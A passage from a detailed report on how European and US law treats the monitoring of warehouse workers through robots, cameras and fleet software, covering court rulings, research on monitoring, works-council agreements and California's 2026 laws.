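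The court saw "serious negligence" in how much data Amazon had stored for an unjustified period. The €15 million fine also reflects breaches that Amazon did not contest. It had not properly informed temporary workers, its notices about video surveillance were incomplete, and several people shared one account for the video software, which had a weak password. An employer could easily repeat the shared-account mistake with a robot fleet dashboard by giving all the supervisors on a shift one login, and nobody could then trace who had looked up a particular worker.

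The Council of State refused to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice because it had no reasonable doubt about how to interpret the GDPR. Its judgment therefore carries weight in other EU countries but does not bind their courts.

### The Hanover ruling on minute-by-minute data

A German court had gone further in Amazon's favour almost three years earlier. In October 2020 the data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony ordered Amazon to stop collecting uninterrupted, minute-by-minute data on the quantity and quality of each person's work at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, and prohibited it from using the data for performance profiles and feedback talks. The administrative court in Hanover overturned the order on 9 February 2023, in case 10 A 6199/20, after a hearing at the warehouse.

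The judges accepted that Amazon needed the data to move people when work backed up, to see who needed training, and to give feedback and make personnel decisions objectively. They recognised that continuous measurement intrudes on workers, but considered the intrusion proportionate. Amazon did not collect the data secretly, and the data covered people's performance at work, not their private lives.

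This ruling is the best authority for an employer who wants an ongoing report on every worker's pace, but it has weaknesses. The court applied section 26 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, and seven weeks later the EU Court of Justice cast doubt on that section in case C-34/21. Germany's Federal Labour Court had also been much stricter in case 1 ABR 46/15, decided in April 2017. It struck down rules that let an insurer record its claims handlers' work in detail throughout the day and compare them with colleagues, because such permanent monitoring violated their personality rights.

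The Hanover court allowed an appeal to the higher administrative court in Lüneburg. An employer who wants to rely on the judgment should first check whether it still stands.

### Filming staff to find clues later

The same Lower Saxony commissioner fined notebooksbilliger.de, an online electronics retailer, €10.4 million in January 2021 for filming employees over two years, including in its warehouse. According to Simmons & Simmons' *German GDPR fine for camera surveillance in warehouse* (2021), the company said it used the cameras to track goods, and that staff could check the recordings if something was missing or damaged. It called this standard practice in logistics.

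The commissioner acknowledged these aims, but held that an employer may film people to uncover crimes only if it has a justified suspicion against specific persons, and only for a limited time. The company had not limited how long it filmed or whom, and in many cases it kept recordings for 60 days. A general hope of deterring theft did not justify filming everyone permanently. Some cameras also covered seating where customers tried out products.

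notebooksbilliger.de changed its cameras to the commissioner's satisfaction but appealed against the fine. It argued that turnover should not be the decisive basis for the amount, and asked whether an authority could fine a company without identifying a manager who had broken the law. The EU Court answered that second question in another company's case, C-807/21, in December 2023. An authority does not have to identify a responsible individual, but it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The €10.4 million is the amount that the commissioner imposed, and the company may have ended up paying less.

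### Notes and cameras at Passo Corese

From 9 to 12 February 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Amazon's warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, where about 1,822 people work. It issued an urgent order on 24 February. The order, *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2026), describes a platform, linked to the attendance system, that prompted managers to talk to employees who had been absent. Managers then typed short notes about the conversation into a free-text field.

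Some prompts depended on the Bradford Factor, a score that gives most weight to short, frequent absences. The usual formula multiplies the total days absent by the square of the number of absences. Ten one-day absences score 1,000 points (10² × 10), while a single ten-day absence scores 10 (1² × 10).

The notes mentioned a pacemaker, herniated discs, a sister's brain tumour and a marriage that was breaking up. Others recorded who had gone on strike. One described a worker as definitely involved in a trade union, with behaviour that needed monitoring. Amazon's policy was to keep this information throughout employment and for up to ten years afterwards. Operations managers could see the data of everyone at the site, and development teams could open it in raw form.

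Italian law prohibits employers from collecting information that is irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude. The Garante found that the notes violated this rule, as well as the GDPR's principles of lawfulness, data minimisation and storage limitation. In one note, a manager had written that a worker kept taking breaks at the same time as a colleague, often left for the toilet and had very low productivity. A supervisor who sees an unexplained gap in a robot's log may be tempted to write something similar if there is a comment field next to it.

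The inspectors also found four cameras with the word "BATHROOM" in their names. Their angle let viewers identify people entering the toilets and a break area, even though a privacy mask partly obscured the picture. Amazon had once identified a security guard who entered one of the toilets, after a worker reported it. Amazon said that the cameras protected common areas such as corridors and routes to emergency exits, but other cameras nearby already covered the same areas extensively, so it was hard to argue that these four were necessary.

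In November 2024, someone moved a vending machine into the view of one Amazon camera. Amazon did not switch on the camera's mask until after 22 December 2025, so for more than a year the camera covered a place where people stopped for a snack.

The Garante ordered Amazon to immediately stop processing the notes and the data from the four cameras. It also gave the company seven days to check its other sites that used the platform and report back. Amazon could challenge the order in court within 30 days. The investigation was still under way, and the Garante left any further decision, such as a fine, for later.

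### What decided the cases

The threshold and scope of each indicator mattered most in France. The court allowed Amazon to flag ten minutes without a scan during direct tasks and to look at short gaps around scheduled breaks, but it did not approve a record of every pause. The Hanover judgment is the exception because it allowed continuous data collection without such thresholds.

Monitoring was also easier to justify when it had a specific purpose. The fast-scan indicator pointed to a possible storage error that someone could correct, whereas notebooksbilliger.de recorded everyone in case something went missing. The Hanover court was again more lenient, accepting feedback and personnel decisions as reasons for continuous measurement.

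Whenever the authorities examined how long companies stored data, the companies could not justify the period. Amazon kept indicators for 31 days in France and notes for up to ten years after employment in Italy, and notebooksbilliger.de kept video for 60 days. The authorities never had to decide how short a period would have been acceptable. An employer with a written reason for each period would be in a much better position than these companies were.

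The location of the cameras mattered a great deal at Passo Corese, where they covered the entrances to toilets and a break area. Who had access to the data also mattered, though it was less decisive. The Garante listed broad access to the notes among its reasons for acting urgently, and the CNIL treated the shared video account as a separate breach.

### Whether monitoring raises output

An employer who says that monitoring is necessary to make people work harder or better assumes that it works, and the evidence for that is poor. Ravid, White and colleagues combined results from 94 independent samples, covering 23,461 people, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022). They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. It increased stress regardless of how employers designed it, although workers had more positive attitudes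 when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive.

Another meta-analysis from 2022, by Siegel, König and Lazar, had much the same result. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.11, with job satisfaction −0.10, and with counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules or deliberately working slowly, 0.09.

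These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress (0.11² ≈ 0.012). An employer could fairly call the average harm modest, but these studies show no average gain in output to offset it.

Monitoring can work in some cases and backfire in others even when its average effect is zero. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software to detect staff theft by looking for specific kinds of misconduct, and found that revenue rose by about 7%. But in a Chinese phone factory, Bernstein (2012) found that output rose by 10 to 15% after the researchers hung curtains that hid production lines from view. The workers had been hiding useful shortcuts while managers could watch them.

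More recent work focuses on software that evaluates people. In experiments by Schlund and Zitek (2024), people felt less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. They also complained more, and in one experiment they came up with fewer ideas. They reacted less strongly when the algorithm was meant to help them improve. Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) surveyed Canadian workers and found more psychological distress among those who felt closely watched, though a survey like this cannot show that the monitoring caused the distress.

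None of these studies involved warehouse robots, and a brainstorming exercise has little in common with picking orders. Warehouse output is also easier to count than most office work, so monitoring might affect it differently.

The research does not undermine the Council of State's judgment, because Amazon did not have to prove that measuring workers makes them faster. Its stated purposes included finding misplaced goods and moving staff to where there was work, and measurements can help with both even if they don't affect anyone's effort. An employer that defends a robot-based pace report as a way to raise output has a harder case. It would need evidence from its own warehouse, such as a trial comparing zones with and without the report, and would have to show that weekly totals would not work as well.

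### Which robot indicators would stand

In the hypothetical warehouse, the gaps between the worker's stops averaged about 75 seconds. A gap of that length would trigger the latency indicator as the CNIL described it, so the system could flag the same person dozens of times a day. For a worker with two scheduled breaks, the version that the Council of State accepted would cover only four short periods, one before and one after each break.

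The ten-minute threshold needs adjusting for robots. A worker can use a handheld scanner at any time but has to wait for a robot to arrive. Suppose the log shows twelve minutes without a stop. If the next robot reached its shelf after nine of those minutes, the worker kept it waiting for only three, well below the threshold. The fleet software also has to account for time spent on indirect tasks, such as training a colleague. Without these corrections, the employer would count time that results from its own planning decisions as the worker's idle time.

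The table applies the rulings to what the employer could compute or store. The assessments are predictions and assume that the employer has informed its workers and met the other requirements of data protection and labour law.

| Data from the robot system | Closest ruling | Likely result | Main condition or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two picks confirmed about a second apart | Amazon France, fast scans | Probably lawful | The employer uses it to find errors, not to set a pace |
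| More than ten minutes without a stop | Amazon France, idle time | Probably lawful | It excludes breaks, indirect tasks and late robots |
| Gaps immediately around scheduled breaks | Amazon France, latency | Probably lawful | The periods stay short |
| Weekly pick totals per worker | Amazon France, CNIL's suggested alternative | Probably lawful | A person considers the circumstances before judging anyone |
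| Every gap and stop, ranked by worker | Amazon Hanover in favour; Amazon France gives little support | Doubtful | It amounts to constant measurement |
| All named stop records, kept for 31 days for any purpose | Amazon France, retention | Probably unlawful | No separate reason for each kind of data |
| Comments on why a worker paused | Amazon Italy, notes | Unlawful if they cover health, union activity or private life | Free text invites such details |
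| Continuous video kept to look for clues | notebooksbilliger.de | Probably unlawful | No specific suspicion and no limit in time |
| Images or tracks of people at toilets and break areas | Amazon Italy, cameras | Probably unlawful | Partial masking does not prevent identification |

The most disputed item is the ranking of every gap and stop. An employer in Lower Saxony could cite the Hanover judgment and argue that continuous figures give it an objective basis for feedback. A French employer would have more difficulty because the Council of State's reasoning depended heavily on the limits built into each indicator. The ranking would probably fail in France, and the German position is too uncertain for an employer to base a bonus system on it.

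Storage is easier to assess. Over 22 working days, one person's 240 daily stops add up to 5,280 records, each with a time and a place. Keeping only weekly totals would reduce these to four or five numbers. The employer may need some individual records temporarily, for example to trace an order a customer says is incomplete, but it can usually keep those without the worker's number. A retention schedule should state how long the employer will keep each kind of record and why.

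Employers can replace the comment field with a fixed list from which supervisors choose the reason for a long gap, such as "item missing", "robot late" or "other task". This prevents supervisors from recording details such as a worker's sciatica or opinion of a strike. The list should also include "personal reason", with no further detail required, so that workers do not have to explain a trip to the toilet.

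#### Where a robot differs from a scanner

A scanner records data when a worker uses it, whereas a robot continuously logs its own position and surroundings, even if the person next to it does nothing. The Hanover court considered it important that Amazon's data covered work performance and not private life. The judgment therefore gives much less support to a robot log that also shows who stood with whom or how often someone went towards the toilets.

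The Council of State assessed each indicator separately, and Amazon's scanners did not film anyone. In a robot system, an employer could combine a long gap with the robot's position and a camera image, and learn far more than from any one of them alone. A court might accept a ten-minute alert but still object if the alert opened a video of the worker, and the French judgment does not support combining the two.

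Because a robot's camera moves, rules about where to mount cameras are not enough. An employer can mark zones on the robot's map where the robot may not go or may not save images. The employer needs to recheck these zones whenever the layout changes. If someone moves a vending machine into a transport aisle, as happened in front of the camera at Passo Corese, the map may still show an ordinary aisle while the robot's camera records people on their break.

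## Agreeing limits with works councils and unions

The French case against Amazon took six years from the CNIL's first inspection to the final judgment. Workers' representatives can settle the same questions before the first robot arrives if the law gives them a say. EU law guarantees only a fairly weak one. Directive 2002/14/EC requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, but employers can still proceed without their agreement. Some countries, including Germany and Italy, generally require an agreement, or a decision from an outside body in its place, before employers introduce equipment that could monitor staff.

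### Germany's test for monitoring devices

A works council is an elected body that represents a company's employees. Employees in Germany can elect one in any workplace with at least five employees, but most small workplaces have none, so nobody there can exercise the rights described here.

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, as quoted by the Bundestag's research service, gives the works council co-determination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees". Co-determination means that the employer needs the council's consent, not just its opinion. The courts ask only whether a device is objectively suitable for monitoring, so the employer needs consent even if it promises never to look at the data. In *Musterbetriebsvereinbarung zur Implementierung von Industrie 4.0*, a model agreement for networked factories, Hornung and Lurtz (2018)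 trace this reading to a 1975 Federal Labour Court ruling on a device that recorded when machines were running and when they stood still.

Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has applied the test broadly. Its *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024) concerned headsets that let supervisors listen to conversations among staff. The court held that the works council has a say even if nobody records or stores the conversations. By analogy, an unrecorded live view through a robot's camera would also meet the test.

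The information does not have to come from the device's own sensors. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), the device was a company Facebook page on which visitors could post comments about employees. A humanoid robot at a reception desk that asks guests how the staff treated them would probably meet the test for the same reason.

#### Why a robot's log meets the test

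The Landesarbeitsgericht in Nuremberg, a regional labour court, confirmed in a case about a shared office calendar that software together with the computer that runs it is a technical device. The fleet software in the hypothetical warehouse easily fits that description. The worked example showed that the employer can derive a named worker's pace and position from the software's log. It makes no difference that the employer wants the times only for planning the next trip.

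No German court appears to have ruled on a mobile robot, but the case of the 1975 device is a close analogy. That device also logged a machine, and the court focused on what the record revealed about the operator. In *Robotik und Arbeitsrecht*, an article on robots and labour law, Giesen likewise concludes that robotics regularly requires co-determination.

The rule may still apply if the system reports group figures instead of individual ones. In case 1 ABR 21/84, decided in 1986, the Federal Labour Court held that the rule can cover group data if the group is small and each member feels the pressure on it, as they do when everyone's pay depends on the joint result. The eight pickers in zone C could be such a group if they shared a bonus.

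A safety laser scanner that only sends a stop signal would fall outside the test. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court also found no right of co-determination when employees used ChatGPT in a web browser, because the employer could not see what they did there. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues from the digital industry association Bitkom, includes the case.

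An employer might try the same argument for a robot such as Stretch, whose logs only the manufacturer can decrypt. The argument would be weak if the employer's dashboard shows waiting times or the manufacturer passes on findings from the logs. Arguing that the equipment belongs to another company is also of little help. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court held that a works council had a say when employees had to use a fingerprint scanner belonging to their employer's customer.

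#### Who negotiates, and what happens in a deadlock

If a company runs all its robots from head office, the works council at the warehouse may not be the right negotiating partner. According to a summary of the headset ruling in the German legal journal Betriebs-Berater (2024), the general works council, which represents several sites jointly, is responsible when only a central IT department can maintain a company-wide system. This holds even if only the individual site can identify a worker. The local council in the headset case lost for this reason, so representatives should settle who is responsible before they start negotiating.

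If talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. As Giesen explains, the board's decision takes the place of an agreement. The works council can go to court to stop the robots from being used in the meantime, but it cannot block them permanently.

The board and the works council can approve only rules that comply with the GDPR and respect workers' personality rights. In its *Beschluss vom 25. April 2017* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht struck down an insurer's monitoring rules even though they had the form of a works agreement.

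A robot project triggers several other rights. Giesen lists co-determination over accident prevention and health protection under no. 7 of the same section, and a right to information and consultation about planned technical equipment under section 90. If the robots fundamentally change the operation, section 111 requires negotiations on how to carry out the change, and the works council can enforce a social plan that reduces the effects on staff.

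### How Italy and France differ

Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute, rewritten in 2015, covers equipment that makes it possible to monitor workers remotely. As in Germany, the rule applies even if monitoring is not the equipment's purpose. An employer may use such equipment only for organisational and production needs, workplace safety or the protection of company property, and needs an agreement with the union representatives before installing it. If they cannot agree, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for authorisation.

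Tools that workers use to do their jobs are exempt from this procedure, and an employer could argue that a picking-assist robot is such a tool. In 2016 the inspectorate treated satellite tracking as an addition to a vehicle, not a work tool, unless the job could not be done without it. By analogy, the robot's screen showing the next item might be exempt, while a video archive or a pace report would need an agreement. Even when a tool is exempt, the employer may use its data in employment decisions only if it has properly informed workers about the tool and the checks made with it, and has complied with data protection law.

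French employers with at least 50 employees must consult the social and economic committee, an elected staff body, before deciding to use any means of monitoring employees. They must also consult it on new technology. The committee usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the employer may then proceed against its advice.

In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because the company had started using them, in what it called a pilot phase, before the committee had given its opinion. A robot trial with real workers and real orders could be suspended for the same reason.

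| Country | What triggers the right | Power of the representatives | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A device objectively suitable for monitoring | Consent | A conciliation board decides |
| Italy | Equipment that makes remote monitoring possible, except work tools | Consent | The labour inspectorate may authorise it |
| France | Means of monitoring employees; new technology | Consultation | The employer decides after the consultation |

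For a company with sites in all three countries, the German and Italian rules will usually determine the timetable.

### What EU law adds for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed EU rules on algorithmic management, and member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It applies to digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that its data rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

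Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on someone's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether that person will exercise a fundamental right such as joining a union. Consent does not lift the ban. Platforms must also explain individual decisions and review them on request. They must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially, and regularly evaluate the systems with those representatives.

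A warehouse employee gets none of these protections, even if fleet software assigns every task, because a company that runs a warehouse with its own staff is not a labour platform. The directive might cover someone who steers robots remotely and receives each job through an app. That person would then have explicit protection against software that analyses private conversations, while a picker filmed by the robot would have to rely on more general law.

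The EU may extend some of these rules to everyone. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management at work. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, Parliament wants employers to consult workers on new or updated systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, working conditions, task allocation or working time. That seems to include fleet software that decides where each picker goes next. The Commission planned to address the subject in its Quality Jobs Act, consult employers' associations and unions in two rounds during 2026, and present a bill by the end of the year.

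As of early December 2026, no such law exists. Even a bill published on schedule would need the approval of Parliament and the member states, and probably a transition period, so it cannot help anyone negotiating over robots now. Parliament has also asked only for consultation, and German works councils already have stronger rights than that.

### A works agreement, clause by clause

Published model agreements cover AI or digital systems in general, so negotiators have to adapt them to robots. The most detailed recent one is Ranft and Wannöffel's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), written at an office that Ruhr University Bochum shares with the union IG Metall. Bitkom's guide gives the employers' view. The two overlap considerably on procedure and differ mainly on enforcement.

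Both describe framework agreements, which set rules for all AI systems in a company. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a works council cannot force an employer to sign one. But it can insist on an agreement about a particular monitoring device, so a council with a reluctant employer should negotiate about the robot fleet itself.

#### Permitted purposes

Ranft and Wannöffel's model agreement rules out collecting and evaluating personal data except for listed purposes, which include system security, correcting technical faults, meeting legal duties to keep records, and checking compliance with works agreements and the law. The list omits collision avoidance and planning the robots' trips because the model was not written for mobile machines, so a robot agreement has to add them.

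The purpose of checking compliance needs narrower wording, because an employer could otherwise search the robots' logs for workers who broke a safety rule and say that it was checking compliance with the law. In the hypothetical warehouse, the clause could limit compliance checks to audits of the system itself and list accident investigation as a separate purpose with its own conditions.

#### Banned analyses

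In IG Metall's *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring* (2022), works council member Holger Schott describes a framework agreement at ZF Wabco, a vehicle parts company, that generally prohibits processing personal data but allows exceptions in justified cases. The agreement rules out monitoring of performance and behaviour from the outset for every system. Schott says such monitoring is employees' greatest fear about "the robot colleague", and that a system is much harder to change once it is in use.

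The ZF Wabco agreement covers digital systems generally, and the interview contains no evidence of how well it works. With a robot fleet, the exceptions would matter more than the ban, since almost every entry in the task log relates to someone. But the ban still helps, because the employer has to explain why it needs each kind of data. Schott reports that systems very often turn out to work without personal data.

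Ranft and Wannöffel's model also forbids using the data for appraisals or warnings, and it requires figures that nobody can trace to an individual. A robot agreement should name the figures it bans. If it bans only "performance monitoring", a manager can claim that a list of waiting times per login is just for planning. A ban on waiting times, pick rates and rankings per person, and on combining robot logs with rosters or scanner logins to produce them, is much harder to get around.

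The clause should cover the pace of work too. 6 River's robots can make people walk faster without a report on any individual. In the Bochum model, the works council takes part in every time study, management needs its agreement to change cycle times, and employees can challenge targets they think are wrong. The employer could accept the same rule for the robots' speed and the number of picks the software plans per hour.

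#### Access

The Bochum model includes a plan showing which group of users may see which data, and for what purpose. Administrators may open the data only for maintenance and repairs, and the employer must document each access. A robot agreement should apply these rules to the live camera view as well as stored files, and should cover the manufacturer's support staff. It should also specify whether supervisors can see workers' current positions on a map, since that is monitoring even if the system deletes the positions a minute later.

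#### Deletion

Works councils often want deletion periods in the agreement, but employers have a legal counterargument. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a December 2024 ruling by the regional labour court of Hesse that data protection as such is not subject to enforceable co-determination under no. 6. A council can reply that deleting a worker's stop times limits how far back a supervisor can look, and so directly concerns monitoring. This argument is reasonable but may not persuade every conciliation board. An employer that wants quick approval still has a good reason to agree to fixed periods.

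Ranft and Wannöffel require data to be deleted once its purpose no longer applies. This repeats the law and leaves room for dispute about when the purpose has ended, so the retention schedule belongs in an annex to the agreement.

#### The manufacturer's use of the data

A works agreement binds the employer but not the robot's manufacturer. The employer should therefore promise to buy or rent robots only under contracts that include the agreed limits, such as bans on training AI models with images of employees and on sending those images to labelling companies. The works council should see those terms before management signs, because a manufacturer has little reason to renegotiate afterwards.

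The employer might also get data back from the manufacturer in a new form, for example as a benchmark comparing its pickers with those at other sites. The ban on individual analyses should apply to such reports, whoever produces them.

#### Change control

A software update can add monitoring functions to a robot that had none. Ranft and Wannöffel want employers to require AI suppliers to fully document every modification and update. Bitkom's guide suggests a standard fact sheet for each system and a traffic-light scheme. Management only has to inform the works council before introducing green systems, while yellow ones need approval from a joint committee and red ones from the general works council. Minor changes such as bug fixes can be exempt.

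This could work well for robots if an update's colour depends on how it changes the handling of data, not on the update's size. A patch that makes the robot brake earlier would be green. A new sensor, report or recipient, or a longer storage period, would be red, even if the change takes the manufacturer one line of code. Urgent safety patches should be installed at once and explained afterwards.

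#### An expert adviser

A German works council that wants to consult an expert normally has to show that it needs one, but section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act treats the need as given if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Gehrmann and colleagues add that the council and the employer must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the cost, and that a labour court can replace the employer's consent if the employer refuses. They cite a reference figure of €833 a day from the documents accompanying the law. At that rate, five days examining a robot's logs would cost €4,165, which is little compared with the price of a robot fleet.

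The same guide suggests making the need for an expert depend on the agreed risk category. A works council should be careful with this, because it could give up part of a right it already has by law. An expert may be most useful for showing that a system classed as green belongs in another category.

#### Sanctions

The Bochum model declares personnel measures invalid if they rest on data obtained in breach of the agreement, and bars the employer from using such data as evidence. Gehrmann and colleagues object that the bar on evidence is ineffective, citing the Federal Labour Court's judgment of 29 June 2023 (2 AZR 296/22), under which a works agreement cannot validly exclude evidence from court. In that case, a camera at the factory gate had allegedly filmed an employee leaving before a shift for which he was paid. A breach of data protection law itself can still lead a court to exclude evidence,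 though the dashcam case shows how uncertain that is.

The works council's remedies are limited as well. Under the *Mitbestimmung* (2021) of the Bundesarbeitsgericht (Federal Labour Court), a council whose rights the employer has violated can demand an end to the unlawful situation, but not the reversal of its consequences. By analogy, the council could have an unapproved pace report switched off, but a worker already moved to a worse shift because of the report would have to bring a separate claim. The employer and the council cannot validly agree on a fine payable to the council for violations, because the court declared such penalties void in 2004.

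The agreement can still usefully commit the employer to deleting the data, telling the worker and the council about the breach, withdrawing the report, and suspending the function until both sides have found the cause. Deletion is the most valuable of these commitments because it removes evidence that the agreement cannot keep out of court.

#### Duration

Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice. If the works council could have enforced the agreement, its rules continue to apply until a new one replaces them. The rules of a voluntary framework agreement don't continue automatically, as Ranft and Wannöffel note, so the council should negotiate for a clause that keeps them in force. Otherwise an employer could give notice once the robots had become indispensable, and the rules would lapse.

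### What unions have demanded over humanoids

The best-known union demands over humanoids are about jobs. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented plans to use Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea responded that not a single robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It warned of a shock to employment and objected that the company wanted to cut labour costs.

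The union demanded the right to withhold consent, which it could also use to limit cameras and logs, but its stated reason was employment. South Korean law offers a separate and weaker way to raise the issue of surveillance, because installing equipment to monitor employees is a subject for consultation in a company's labour-management council.

The United Auto Workers (UAW) in the United States takes a similar position. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports on a speech by UAW president Shawn Fain at the union's June 2026 convention. Fain described AI and robotics as a growing threat to manufacturing jobs, and the union wants workers to share in the productivity gains. General Motors had about 50 cobots at its Factory ZERO in Detroit and had recently laid off more than 1,000 workers connected with electric cars. The article mentions no demands about cameras,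 logs or individual performance data, though the UAW may have raised these elsewhere.

Demands about surveillance come more clearly from bodies in German-speaking countries, such as ZF Wabco's works council and the Austrian Chamber of Labour. One likely reason is that a German works council can legally stop a monitoring device but has no comparable power over the decision to automate, so it makes sense to negotiate hardest over data. American and South Korean car workers have strong unions that bargain over wages and employment, where their members see the greater danger.

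The priority is understandable, since losing a job is worse than having a robot log one's pauses, but neither demand can replace the other. A company could promise to keep every employee and still rank them all second by second, or accept a strict ban on individual reports and use anonymous robot data to decide which jobs to eliminate. Ranft and Wannöffel put a clause against redundancies caused by AI in the same agreement as the ban on performance monitoring. Negotiators who copy that approach should keep the clauses separate, so that management cannot offer a job guarantee in return for access to the logs.

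### Employers' objections

Delay is the most common complaint. *Brennpunkt Digitalisierung und Mitbestimmung*, by the law firm CMS, contrasts rapid digitalisation with the restrictive case law on no. 6, after a Hamburg court had applied the rule to a cinema operator's Twitter account. The criticism has some force, because a test that covers nearly any software with a login also covers many systems that nobody would use for monitoring, and each can take months to negotiate.

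Robots that log people's routes and working times are not such a marginal case, however, and much of the delay is avoidable. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers* (2026), another law firm's advice to companies, recommends checking the works council's rights early. Bitkom's guide proposes fast-track procedures, temporary trials and an agreed list of people who could chair a conciliation board. The Bochum model allows pilots of up to three months, which the parties can extend once by up to three more. A pilot with five robots, no individual reports and a fixed end date would let the employer test the machines while the talks continue.

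Cooperation may be hardest in the industries that use these robots. Ranft and Wannöffel cite surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre, in which management and works councils cooperated on AI in about half of the companies. The other half, where there was more conflict, were mainly smaller companies in manufacturing, transport and logistics. Employees accepted AI more readily in the cooperative companies, though this may be because those companies were already easier places to work.

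Employers also object to giving a works council a veto over safety equipment, and a dispute about deletion periods should indeed not keep a robot from detecting people. Section 87 limits this risk because it applies only where legislation or a collective agreement has not already settled the matter. If safety law requires a robot to stop for a person, the works council cannot demand one that does not stop. It can negotiate over the choices the law leaves open, such as whether the robot uses a laser scanner or a camera and whether it stores the images.

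The two sides could also approve live detection immediately and keep all data storage switched off until they have agreed on it. If the manufacturer cannot supply the robot in that condition, the employer has discovered an important limitation of the product. Delay is harder to justify when a new robot would replace dangerous work, because more workers are injured with each month of negotiation. A works council should take that into account when it sets its timetable.

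A more serious objection is that a strict ban on individual analysis could mean losing useful data. A supervisor might not notice that a new picker is struggling because the robot keeps stopping on the wrong side of the shelf. If a manager accused a worker of being slow, the worker might be unable to use the log to show that the robots had arrived late.

Zone averages would reveal some of these problems, and an agreement can provide for the rest. It could let workers see their own records and use them in their defence, and permit a time-limited study, with the works council's consent, when the averages suggest a fault. The employer would still lose the ability to search everyone's data for unexpected patterns. Some of those patterns might have been valuable, and negotiators should acknowledge that loss. But workers bear most of the risk from such searches, and employers have little evidence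 that monitoring individuals raises output.

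## Meeting the rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR for employees. A warehouse operator in Ohio doesn't need a works council's consent to bring in robots, and no federal law requires it to show a legal basis before it logs its workers' locations. Separate federal and state statutes restrict particular places, kinds of data or decisions, so an employer may face almost no rules on a robot in one state and need a signed release from every worker in another. British law still has the GDPR's structure, although Parliament loosened some of its rules in 2025.

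American law restricts sound recording more widely than any other kind of robot data collection. The federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits recording a private conversation unless at least one participant consents, and California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential one. If a robot records two pickers talking beside it, the employer isn't a participant and may have nobody's consent. Employers have much more freedom with silent video, though some states require notice. Connecticut makes employers tell staff in writing before monitoring them on the premises by camera or other electronic means, which would include a robot.

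### California's laws of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills relevant to workplace robots. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored all three with the Teamsters union, calls them the first of their kind in the country.

| Law | Applies from | A robot's camera | A robot's log | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947: discipline and dismissal | 1 July 2027 | Only if software turns the images into a score or recommendation about someone | Not the raw log, but a score or recommendation computed from it | $500 |
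| AB 1331: bathrooms | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the employer uses it to monitor people in a bathroom | Yes, on the same condition | Up to $500 |
| AB 1883: emotions and neural data | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if AI infers emotions from it | Only if AI infers emotions from it | Up to $500 |

AB 1331 and AB 1883 do not specify a start date. The law firm Wiley explains in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* that such laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year.

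#### Discipline and dismissal: SB 947

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes databases and datasets, so the law covers software that ranks pickers by pace or recommends a warning, but not a robot's log alone.

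An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on one "primarily" (the law does not define the word), a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

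The corroboration requirement has a weakness: the reviewer may consult evaluations, work product or witnesses, but may also use the same data that produced the system's output. A supervisor could check a long gap by rereading the same two timestamps in the robot's log. That would catch an arithmetic error, but it wouldn't show whether a missing item or a late robot caused the gap.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical essay on the law, compares this review with Amazon's earlier practice. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. In roughly a year, the company dismissed about 300 of the roughly 2,500 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency. The data came from scanners, so the case applies to robots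 only by analogy, and the figures don't show how often a supervisor intervened. But they are a reason to ask how many recommendations reviewers reject, since having a reviewer proves little by itself.

Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used a system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer also may not use a system to infer protected characteristics, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. Robot data could be used for both. Frequent trips towards the toilets might suggest a pregnancy or a disability, and a record of who stands with whom might help identify the people organising a union.

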